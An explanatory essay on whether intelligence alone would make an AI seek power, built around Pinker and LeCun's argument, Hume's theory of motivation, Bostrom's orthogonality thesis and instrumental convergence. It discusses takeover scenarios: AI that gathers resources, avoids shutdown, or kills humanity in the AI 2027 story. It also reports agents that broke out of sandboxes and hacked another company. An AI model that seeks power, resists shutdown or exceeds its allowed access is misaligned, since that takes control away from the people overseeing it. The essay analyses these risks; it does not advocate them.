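# Can intelligence alone make an AI seek power? The is-ought objection and its replies

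## The argument that intelligence brings no wish for power

People who worry about advanced AI often describe a future machine that outthinks humans and then takes control from them. Proponents of one long-standing objection accept that computers may come to reason better than people. They deny that better reasoning would make a computer want anything new, and in particular that it would make a computer want to rule. They argue that humans happen to be both intelligent and ambitious, and that the people who worry have wrongly inferred that intelligence itself produces ambition.

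The best-known versions of this argument come from the psychologist Steven Pinker and from Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on neural networks. Pinker (2015) wrote *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* in response to a question from the website Edge about machines that think. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and concluded that the goals themselves are separate from intelligence: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He attributed the existence of despots and serial killers to circuits that natural selection shaped in the human brain, and argued that an engineered system need not have those circuits.

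LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same case in September 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They compared intelligence to horns, sharp claws and the ability to fly, which help animals survive without creating a drive to dominate. Among other clever animals, they wrote, female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males live in looser groups and often fight, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the males occasionally fight over females. Zador and LeCun inferred that the pursuit of dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and added that the people who seek powerful positions are rarely the cleverest.

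The paper gives no measurements for any of this, and two species are a small sample. But one intelligent animal with no desire to dominate is enough to show that intelligence can exist without that desire, and the female elephant is a plausible candidate. Male elephants fit less well because they fight for dominance, but by the paper's own account they do so because winning gets them mates, so even here dominance serves another goal.

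### Goals, agents and power

The dispute depends on a few terms that people use loosely in everyday speech. An *agent* is anything that picks its actions by how well they serve a goal, such as a driver choosing the quickest way home. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, such as hearing a favourite song. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants because it helps to reach another goal, such as seeing a dentist to keep one's teeth healthy.

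*Power* is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including through resources, influence and continued operation. A household with savings has more power than one without, because it can move, change jobs or get through a bad year. A *will to dominate* is a wish to control others for the sake of control itself. A manager who insists on approving every holiday request only because they like having the say has a mild form of it. A host who takes a drunken guest's car keys does not, because she controls what he does only to keep him alive.

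"Want" has a thin sense throughout. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker explained purpose as a kind of control: a system compares the current state of the world with a goal state and acts to close the gap, so a thermostat has a purpose. Some writers find this sense too thin. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* (2026), for example, argues that predictions about AI depend on whether a system really wants anything, as a conscious being does. Neither Pinker's argument nor the main reply to it depends on the answer, since both use the thin sense.

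### The argument in steps

In numbered form the argument comes to this:

1. Intelligence consists of knowledge and skill in reasoning.
2. No knowledge or reasoning yields a goal by itself.
3. A will to dominate is a goal.
4. So intelligence alone does not yield a will to dominate.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Premise 3 is true by definition. Premise 1 is a choice of definition, close to the ones in the essays, except that those mention a goal. Pinker speaks of means "to attain a goal", and Zador and LeCun speak of applying knowledge and skills "in pursuit of a goal". On both definitions, a system can use intelligence only if it already has a goal. The argument shows only that this goal did not come from intelligence, not where it did come from.

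The argument depends mainly on premise 2, and the thermostat shows why that premise is plausible. Its thermometer registers a fact, the temperature of the room, and its dial holds a goal, say 19 degrees. If an engineer added a better thermometer, a weather forecast and a detailed model of the house, the device would hold 19 degrees more cheaply and more exactly, but the dial would not move to 21. Pinker makes the general point in his 2019 essay, where he accuses people who write AI horror stories of confusing "beliefs with desires, inferences with goals".

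That phrase is the closest either essay comes to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who held that reason alone does not move anyone to act. Neither Pinker nor Zador and LeCun cite Hume as support. Pinker instead draws on the computing pioneer Alan Turing, the founder of cybernetics Norbert Wiener, and Thomas Hobbes, who called reasoning a form of reckoning. The Humean form of the argument is therefore a reconstruction. It is useful because the essays mostly assert premise 2, while Hume and his successors argued for it. But it also makes every serious objection to Hume an objection to the argument about machines.

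The same premises also imply that intelligence alone brings no wish to obey people, so an AI's intelligence is no more reason to expect it to obey than to expect it to dominate.

Pinker seems to lose sight of this when he discusses badly chosen goals. One standard worry is that an AI told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level might flood a town to do it. He replies that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends are part of intelligence itself, so a brilliant system would not make such a stupid mistake. But balancing goals helps the town only if its safety is already among the goals. Working out what the operators meant is a cognitive skill, but acting on it also requires a wish to do what they meant, and by premise 2 no amount of understanding produces that wish.

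### From the narrow claim to the wide claim

Line 4 is the *narrow claim* that intelligence by itself does not produce a will to dominate. The essays then make the much stronger *wide claim* that an intelligent AI will not seek power unless someone builds a wish for power into it.

Zador and LeCun argue that a sentient AI wouldn't want to take over the world. They write that machine intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it, and that even if robot armies fight a third world war, the robots "will remain under our command". In 2015, Pinker asks why an AI would want to disable its safeguards. He also argues that a human villain who built robots for mass murder would need many unlikely things to go right. In 2019, he grants that one can imagine a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can switch off, and advises against building one.

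The wide claim does not follow from the narrow one. It needs two more premises:

5. An AI system has only the goals that people deliberately give it.
6. Nothing seeks power unless it has a will to dominate.

With these premises, the wide claim does follow. By premise 6, a machine that sought power would have a will to dominate, and by premise 5, somebody must have given it that will. The narrow claim gives premise 5 some support because it rules out intelligence as another source of goals. The authors add that machines, unlike animals, never went through natural selection.

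Premise 6 gets almost no defence, and as a general rule it is false. People who save for retirement acquire power in the sense defined above, though most have no interest in ruling anybody. A defender has to make a weaker claim, perhaps that machines would seek power only in small and harmless amounts.

Pinker overlooks the premise in his 2015 essay when he considers the fear that an AI might be so good at one of its programmed goals, "like commandeering energy", that it would override others, like human safety. He treats gathering energy as a goal the programmers set. His opponents mean a system that was given no goal about energy but gathers it because more energy helps with its assigned task.

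He answers the fear with an engineering argument that builders will add safeguards, progress is slow, and there will be time to learn from each version. The 2019 essay adds that death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95 percent since their highs in the early twentieth century, and that a machine without human helpers would be a brain in a vat. These may be good reasons for calm, but they bear on whether people would catch and stop a power-seeking machine, not on the wide claim that there would be no such machine.

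In the main reply, critics accept the narrow claim but reject premise 6. They argue that almost any goal, combined with facts about the world, gives an agent a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't care about control for its own sake.

Researchers call this idea *instrumental convergence*. In *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, a journalist's account of the debate, Clark writes that seeking power requires "competence aimed at a goal" but no desire for domination. Arepo (2026) criticizes this reply in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* and suggests that the idea may be too unclear to have predicted anything about real systems.

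### What LeCun and Pinker argue now

The core of the argument has hardly changed in a decade. Pinker's 2015 lines reappear almost word for word in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), in a thread of the same passage that Popular Science printed as *We're told to fear robots*, and in the 2019 essay. As Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun told the *Financial Times* that "intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate," in an interview that CoinGeek relayed. He also wrote in a social media post, reported by The Decoder, that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, and that the urge to dominate is a separate drive that varies from person to person.

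In 2026 LeCun relies more on what machines cannot do. Speaking at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September, he said large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are very limited and not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). In Seoul on 12 October he called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, as 박 reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026).

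This is a different argument, and by LeCun's own forecast it is temporary. In *Learning Abstractions*, an interview for the journal *Daedalus* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says there is "no question" that machines will at some point match human intelligence in every domain. Once they do, his case will rest only on the argument from motive and the quality of the engineering.

The same interview contains a technical version of the argument from motive. LeCun wants to build systems with a world model, a component that predicts what each possible action would lead to. Someone specifies a target state, and an optimisation procedure searches for a sequence of actions that reaches it, so the search does not choose its own target. He says AI systems will work like a staff of research assistants and, however clever they get, "we will still be their boss". This design determines who picks the target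 but not which intermediate steps the search will select, and the main reply is about those steps.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. That autumn, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* and stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". The first of his four arguments, about capability, is that intelligence is not a single quantity of power that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. Alexander (2026) replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that he needs nothing more philosophical than three claims: GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will pass human beings.

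The two men disagree here about how capable machines will become, which doesn't affect whether the narrow claim is true. Pinker's case for the wide claim is more vulnerable, because in 2015 it relied on progress being "hype-defyingly slow". Alexander recalls that as late as 2023 Pinker doubted that the systems of the day would improve exponentially. If more capable machines arrive faster than he expected, there is less time to learn from each version.

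Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published on 23 November, opens with a passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The AI has been covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and the remaining humans are in the way. It acts out of neither hatred nor love of control, so the story could hold even if intelligence brings no wish for power, though one may find it absurd on other grounds. Pinker's audience is still interested in whether intelligence brings such a wish. The first question in Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, a podcast episode with Pinker from the same week, is whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

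In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, on their own. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the fault lay with leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. He offered this as reassurance, and it is reassuring as far as the narrow claim goes, because nothing in his account involves a machine that wants to rule. But if he is right, the agents broke into another company's systems while following instructions, without anyone having given them a wish for power. A single break-in is far from domination, but it is still a difficulty for the wide claim that a machine will seek power only if somebody has built in the wish.

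## Hume on facts, oughts and motives

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued for premise 2, that no knowledge or reasoning yields a goal by itself. The same book contains his more famous claim about "is" and "ought". Only the first claim supports the argument about machines, but the two are easy to confuse because both separate facts from something practical.

### Two claims in the *Treatise*

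Hume makes his famous claim about "is" and "ought" at the end of *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of the third book. He complains that in every system of morality he has met, the author writes for a while about God or human affairs in sentences with "is" and "is not", then suddenly uses "ought" or "ought not" in every sentence. Hume says that "ought" "expresses some new relation or affirmation", so the author should explain how it can follow from sentences that lack it. Philosophers use the names Hume's Law and the *is-ought gap* for the resulting logical thesis that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that are only about what is. For example, if a doctor reports that penicillin would kill a certain patient, nobody can deduce that the nurse ought to withhold it without adding a premise such as "nurses ought not to kill patients".

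The other claim is about psychology. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the second book, Hume sets out to prove that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". He says reasoning either compares ideas, as in arithmetic, or finds out from experience what causes what. A merchant adds up his account with a customer, but the total affects what he does only because he wants to settle the debt. Knowledge of causes is similar. Hume writes that it cannot concern us to know that one thing causes another if we are indifferent to both. Someone who learns that copper salts turn a flame green will buy some only if she wants a green flame, or something a green flame would get her.

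Hume also argues that desires and emotions, which he calls *passions*, do not represent anything. A belief can be false because it represents the world. Anger, he says, no more refers to an object than being thirsty does, or being "more than five foot high". Since reason is concerned only with truth and falsehood, it cannot correct a passion. He notoriously concludes that it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on his finger.

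The comparison with height is hard to accept, since people are usually angry about something. Later Humeans have a better version of the argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes as perhaps the most sophisticated on their side. Beliefs and desires differ in their *direction of fit*. A person who believes it is raining should drop the belief when she sees a dry street, but a farmer who wants rain can go on wanting it through a month of dry weather, because his desire doesn't describe the weather. Humeans infer that no belief could function as a desire. Their view that beliefs never move an agent to act without a desire is called the *Humean theory of motivation*.

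Hume uses the claim about motives as a premise in an argument about morality, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* calls the Influence Argument. The argument is that moral distinctions can influence what people do and reason alone cannot, so moral distinctions do not come from reason alone. Hume defends the claim about motives without mentioning "ought", so it could be true even if some argument did derive an "ought" from an "is".

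### Why the argument needs the claim about motives

The is-ought gap limits what anyone can deduce, so by itself it has no bearing on what a machine will want. Believing that the strong ought to rule is different from wanting to dominate, and a person can do either without the other. A tired clerk may agree that he ought to apply for the manager's job but have no desire to do so. A toddler who grabs every toy in the room has drawn no conclusions about what ought to be. Hume himself writes that "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it".

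Resting the argument about machines on the is-ought gap would also mean relying on a claim that logicians have long disputed. In 1960 Arthur Prior attacked the gap with a dilemma. "It is raining" entails "either it is raining or Jones ought to pay Smith". If that either-or sentence counts as an ought-claim, an ought has followed from an is. If it does not, we can add "it is not raining" and deduce "Jones ought to pay Smith" from two premises, neither of which is an ought-claim. Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, replies that a sentence is normative if a change in the norms alone could change whether it is true. When it is not raining, the either-or sentence meets that test, so the second deduction does have an ought-claim among its premises. When it is raining, the sentence is true whatever the norms require, and Russell limits the law so that it does not forbid harmless deductions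 like Prior's first one. Her version is weaker than the slogan "no ought from an is", but it keeps most of the slogan's point.

Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, offered a more realistic counterexample. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars." Searle argues that Jones has therefore promised to pay, that by promising he has placed himself under an obligation, that he is therefore under an obligation, and that, other things being equal, he ought to pay. Searle claims that these steps need only ordinary facts, facts about English and tautologies. One objection is that he has assumed a moral principle about keeping promises without stating it. He replies that this principle is a tautology, like "triangles are three-sided", because to promise is to undertake an obligation. He also insists that Jones ought to pay whether or not paying serves anything Jones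 wants.

Even if Searle is right, Jones may follow every step, agree that he ought to pay, and still not pay. None of the steps mentions a desire of his, and a machine that worked through them would learn that Jones owes five dollars without acquiring any wish to collect the money. If Searle and Prior are both wrong and no ought can be derived from facts, a machine might still want to rule, since it can have a desire that it never deduced. The argument about machines therefore depends entirely on the claim about motives.

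### Deriving a desire and causing one

Hume denies that reasoning alone can produce a desire, but he accepts that desires have causes. Some desires are what he calls "instincts originally implanted in our natures", such as benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children. Others come from events. When somebody injures him, he says, he often feels a resentment that makes him want that person to suffer, apart from any advantage to himself. The injury causes this wish, but he does not infer the wish from it, as he might infer from a bruise that he will be sore tomorrow.

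Training can leave an AI system with a goal that it did not reason its way to, much as breeding can with dogs. If a breeder breeds from the most protective pups of each litter for ten generations, she will end up with dogs that guard the house, even though none of them reasoned that they should.

Hume also allows that reason can excite a passion by informing us that a suitable object for it exists. A man becomes furious when he learns that his brother has been cheating him, but only if he already resents being cheated. Information can also end a desire. Hume says that he may long for a fruit until someone convinces him that it tastes bad. So even on Hume's account, what an agent wants can change a good deal as it learns.

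The words "by itself" in premise 2 are therefore important, because a system that grows more intelligent may acquire new desires if it already has dispositions that new knowledge can trigger. Pinker's complaint that writers of AI horror stories confuse beliefs with desires does not rule this out. Hume also gives little support to premise 5, that an AI system has only the goals people deliberately give it. He rules out pure reasoning as a source of goals, but goals could still come from selection, experience or training without anyone intending them.

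*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that stories of AI catastrophe are highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute split between intelligence and values. On this view, perception, learning and reasoning all evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". That is plausible about animals, but Hume could accept it, because the animal's needs came first and shaped its learning. It doesn't follow that reasoning would give needs to a system that started with none, or that a system with odd goals could not reason well about how to reach them.

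### Beliefs that might motivate by themselves

Philosophers who think Hume was wrong about motives pose the more direct challenge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Humean theory is still the dominant view, but Thomas Nagel, John McDowell, Jonathan Dancy, Thomas Scanlon and Russ Shafer-Landau, among others, reject it. They hold that a moral belief can move a person without help from a desire she already had. On one version, believing that it is right to keep a promise is enough to give her some motivation to keep it. On another, the belief first produces a desire, and the two then move her together. *Besire theorists*, as PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* calls them, hold that a single mental state can be both a belief and a motive.

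These philosophers appeal partly to experience. If asked why she resisted a strong temptation, a person will probably say that she thought it was right, without mentioning any desire. Shafer-Landau adds the case of a woman who persuades herself that she wants to be a lawyer. She enrols in law school, finds that the work doesn't interest her, and drops out after a summer of carpentry. He argues that she never had the desire, so her mistaken belief that she had it must explain why she enrolled.

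Humeans answer that people are poor judges of their own motives, and that the student may have wanted prestige or her parents' approval. They also give the example of two people who both believe they have a duty to give to famine relief, when only one of them gives. This suggests that the belief was not enough to motivate giving. Their opponents reply that the person who didn't give may have had a competing motive, or that the two may have differed in some other belief.

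Each side can redescribe the other's examples, because a Humean can nearly always suggest another hidden desire and an anti-Humean another hidden belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves it uncertain how, or whether, the dispute can be settled. An unsettled dispute is a weak basis for confident forecasts about machines, so it also matters what would change if Hume were wrong.

Premise 2 would be false as it stands, because at least one kind of knowledge would yield a goal. An intelligent system might then acquire moral aims by learning moral truths. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists three conditions for this to happen reliably: there must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and knowing it must compel the agent to act on it. He calls the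 combination a "tall order" but grants that it may hold.

Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, reports a 2020 survey in which about 65 percent of philosophers who work on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41 percent accepted or leaned towards *moral internalism*, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it, while about 45 percent favoured the opposite view. Dung adds that people who believe in objective moral truths are more likely to reject internalism, so fewer of them probably hold both views than the separate figures suggest.

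Dung then argues that internalism would not protect anybody. Internalists typically offer it as an account of what counts as a sincere moral judgment. They accept that someone could write excellent papers on ethics and be unmoved by them, but say that such a person is not really making moral judgments. He imagines a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns all humans into paperclips. Internalism implies that the superintelligence did not mean what it said, but that would not stop it from killing.

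This answers internalism as a thesis about the word "judgment". It is less effective against philosophers who think that moral understanding itself produces motivation, because their claim is about how minds work. On J. L. Mackie's reading, Plato thought that knowledge of the Good would overrule every contrary inclination, which is why his philosopher-kings could have unchecked power. Present-day philosophers reject such a strong view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They accept that other desires can outweigh a moral motive, and an AI system might have strong competing desires.

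None of this shows that the machine would want to dominate. Anti-Humeans discuss beliefs about things like keeping promises and relieving famine. To argue that intelligence leads to a love of control, someone would have to name a belief that produces it, show that any sufficiently intelligent system would come to hold that belief, and show that holding it would be enough. One candidate is "The wisest ought to govern." But a system that sought power for that reason would want it for the sake of good government and not for its own sake, so it would have no will to dominate. The narrow claim can therefore hold even if premise 2 is false in its general form, but its defenders would have to argue for it without relying on Hume's rule.

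If knowledge can change an agent's aims, it might also change good ones. *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, supposes that Immanuel Kant was right against Hume and that rational beings converge on the same values as they learn. Machines built to be friendly might then discover some cosmic purpose in which humans do not matter, and reluctantly set humans aside. This would require that such a purpose exists, that a machine finds it, and that it leaves humans out, so the scenario is a possibility rather than a forecast.

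### Malice, kindness and the orthogonality thesis

If Hume is right, intelligence alone can't create kindness, any more than it can create obedience or malice. He lists both benevolence and resentment among the instincts, which don't come from reason. He follows his remark about the scratched finger with a less often quoted one, that it is equally consistent with reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) concludes from Hume that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter", so people who want them will have to design for them.

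One way to resist this symmetry is to look for evidence that kindness and intelligence develop together, whatever reason can do alone. Dung recounts that Peter Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths and suggests that learning to respond to moral features of a situation may be linked to learning to respond to features of the world in general. Dung replies that being good at working out what one ought to do is different from caring about it. The reply is sound, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Railton's suggestion is about how minds develop, and only evidence about AI systems can show whether it applies to them. If it does, Pinker has a better reason for optimism than the separation of intelligence from goals.

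People on the other side of the AI debate rely on the same separation. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph on which almost every point is a possible agent. A brilliant agent might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might soon make itself less intelligent.

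Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays, and who would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom does not need to decide whether it is, because the man could still be excellent at planning how to satisfy it.

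Hume's theory helps the thesis by blocking one objection to it, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs and that those beliefs would then give it certain motives. But Bostrom says that the thesis does not presuppose the theory, and he describes three ways in which it could be true even if Hume was wrong:

- An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do.
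- High intelligence might not involve acquiring any of the beliefs that motivate by themselves.
- Someone might build a highly intelligent system so alien that it had nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires, and still direct it at any chosen goal.

He makes a similar point about moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. A system could be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to fully understand such facts.

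Pinker and LeCun could use only part of this argument. Overriding desires would save the orthogonality thesis but not premise 2, because a belief would still have produced a motive, even if other desires outweighed it. The second possibility suits them better. If a system can become highly intelligent without ever acquiring a motivating belief, then its intelligence has given it no goal. Bostrom's paper leaves open whether real systems could avoid such beliefs while learning as much about human life as their work requires.

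The orthogonality thesis is also only about what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, including one that respects human beings. The thesis is no basis for estimating how often the systems engineers build would turn out malicious or kind.

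## Intelligence with and without goals

Premise 1 of the argument about machines defines intelligence as knowledge and skill in reasoning. It leaves out goals, though many definitions that AI researchers use include them. The choice of definition matters because a system can have a reason to gather resources or avoid being switched off only if it has a goal.

### Three definitions

The definition closest to premise 1 is that intelligence is accurate prediction. Some intelligence tests measure something like this, for example by having a person supply the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) shows that a more complicated formula also produces those four numbers but continues with 58. People who answer 10 are using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. A machine that applied this rule to enough data might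 forecast diseases, prices or storms very well. On this definition, it could be extremely intelligent without wanting anything, so the objection holds in full.

The second definition, which Pinker and Bostrom both use, treats intelligence as skill at finding means to a given goal. A satnav has this skill before anyone enters a destination, but it cannot plan a route until someone does.

Legg and Hutter propose the third definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They drew it from definitions of human intelligence by psychologists and other experts, and turned it into a formula:

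$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent. It can be any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game. It answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well the agent is doing.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total cannot exceed 1.
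- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in binary digits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the final score. Each extra digit halves the weight, so simple environments count most. This is Occam's razor again.
- $E$ is the set of all environments of this kind that a computer could in principle simulate, and the $\Sigma$ sign adds up the agent's weighted rewards across them.
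- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the result, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose an agent expects to earn 0.8 in each of two games, one with a 3-digit description and one with a 10-digit description. The first game adds 0.8 × 1/8, or 0.1, to the agent's score, and the second adds 0.8 × 1/1024, or about 0.0008. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing useful in the others. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a simple program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

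Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment. Critics also dispute the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also think of general intelligence as achieving many goals in many environments, but they deny that any non-arbitrary method can combine the results into one number. These are good reasons to distrust rankings of intelligence, but they don't refute the link between intelligence and goals.

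In the formula, the goal comes from the environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward for each correct guess. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the experimenter rewarded wrong guesses instead, the same agent would learn to guess zero or two. Its aim is fixed in a narrow sense, since it always pursues reward, but the experimenter decides what earns the reward, much as an animal trainer decides what earns a treat.

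The formula also gives a low score to a clever agent that doesn't care about the reward. Bostrom's brilliant sand-counting agent would do badly in most environments, unless earning reward helped it count sand. A high score therefore reflects motivation as well as skill, so the measure is of little use for telling the two apart.

Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without an objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they say its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This goes too far, because anyone can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, even if the forecaster has no objective. Their claim is more convincing about systems that act. On the second and third definitions, a system can use its intelligence only when it has a goal. That goal may still come from outside, so the narrow claim still holds. But the main reply requires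 only that the system have a goal, and on these definitions it has one whenever it uses its intelligence.

### A forecaster, a chatbot and an agent

It is not always obvious whether a system has a goal. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* describes a test that Sutton, a computer scientist, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Under this test, a system has a goal if treating it as having one helps people understand its behaviour. A chess program passes, because someone who assumes it is trying to win can predict many of its moves without knowing how it works.

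A weather model has no goal of its own. It takes in readings of temperature, pressure and wind, and calculates the chance of rain tomorrow. Saying that it is trying to be right adds nothing to this description. A system that was trying to be right might look for ways to get more weather stations built, but the model only calculates with the readings it has. The goal belongs to the farmer who wants to know whether to cut hay tomorrow. If engineers doubled the model's accuracy, she would have a better forecast, but the model would still have no goal that power could serve.

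Pinker's argument works best for machines without goals. In his 2015 essay, he says that a device designed to predict an epidemic need not be designed to attract a mate. But in the same sentence he mentions a device that drives a car, and that device has a goal, because it chooses each turn to reach a destination.

A question-answering system is harder to classify. Suppose a restaurant owner asks a chatbot how to get more customers by spring. It replies with a plan to advertise, open on Mondays and borrow money to take over the premises next door. The owner supplied the goal and the chatbot found ways to achieve it, so the chatbot used intelligence in Pinker's sense. The plan involves getting money and space, although she mentioned neither. But nothing happens until she acts on the plan, and she can ignore the loan.

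The chatbot may also have a goal of its own, such as pleasing the person asking, if its developers trained it to give answers that people like. That depends on whether it chooses its answers for their effect on the person, and answering questions isn't enough to show that it does.

Now suppose an engineer puts the same chatbot in a loop. In such systems, as Tarsney (2025) describes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a user states an objective in ordinary language, the language model makes a plan, and the system carries it out automatically and updates it as results come in. The restaurant owner asks for more customers and gives the system access to her email and bank account. The system places some advertisements, finds that bookings have barely risen, and tries something else.

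This system has a goal in the same thin sense that a thermostat does. The owner supplied the goal, and the engineer let the system act on it. If the account runs low, a loan is a useful next step, and this time the system can apply for one itself.

Putting the language model in the loop does not make it more intelligent. Pinker and LeCun can fairly point out that the goal did not come from its intelligence. But this also means that a model's lack of a goal is weak protection, because an engineer can give it one without improving the model.

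### Why build a system that has goals?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks why she would need desires at all. He asks why she could not play chess, write emails, manage someone's finances and direct air traffic without wanting to do these things or anything else. Most technology performs tasks for people and has desires only in a loose metaphorical sense. Gallow calls this a fair concern about Bostrom's argument, but he grants that Sia has desires so that he can work out what would follow.

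Whether Sia could do these jobs without desires depends partly on what "desire" means. If a desire has to be felt, she might do all of them without one. If a desire is only a goal in the thermostat's sense, she could not direct air traffic without one, because she would have to choose instructions by whether they will keep the planes apart. A system could write an email on request without such a goal, in the way a chatbot answers a question, but a good deal of useful work does require one.

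Tarsney accepts that it is "not at all obvious" that a sufficiently capable system must be an agent. He thinks people will build agents anyway, because a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour and could be worth an enormous amount of money. Laws or accidents could prove this forecast wrong. But even LeCun's preferred design, which has a target state, is an agent in this sense.

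If Tarsney is right, people will give AI systems goals on purpose, as premise 5 of Pinker's and LeCun's case requires, but most of these will be ordinary goals like finding customers. The wide claim then depends on whether power would be useful to systems with such goals.

### Reasoning about means and reflecting on ends

None of the three definitions explicitly mentions the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having, which many people would count as part of intelligence. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that this ability is a problem for the standard case for AI risk. They reconstruct that case as an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that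 superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but say that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means *general intelligence*, the kind humans have but more of it, which includes reflecting on goals. In the second it means *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find means to a goal. An argument fails if a key word changes meaning between its premises. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* raises a similar objection and lists three conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

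Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. A person brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether this was a good way to spend a life, and stop. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a mind far superior to ours could not do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see where the danger comes from. Programs already play Go far better than any human, and they threaten nobody, because they take only the board into account. A dangerous program would have to take into account facts outside the game, such as that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon describe this as moving to a wider *frame*, where a frame determines what is relevant to a problem. They compare a foot soldier, who looks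 for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

Müller and Cannon find an arbitrary limit in the usual story, where an advanced Go program can think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They argue that a machine able to widen its frame enough to have the first thought could widen it further and have the second.

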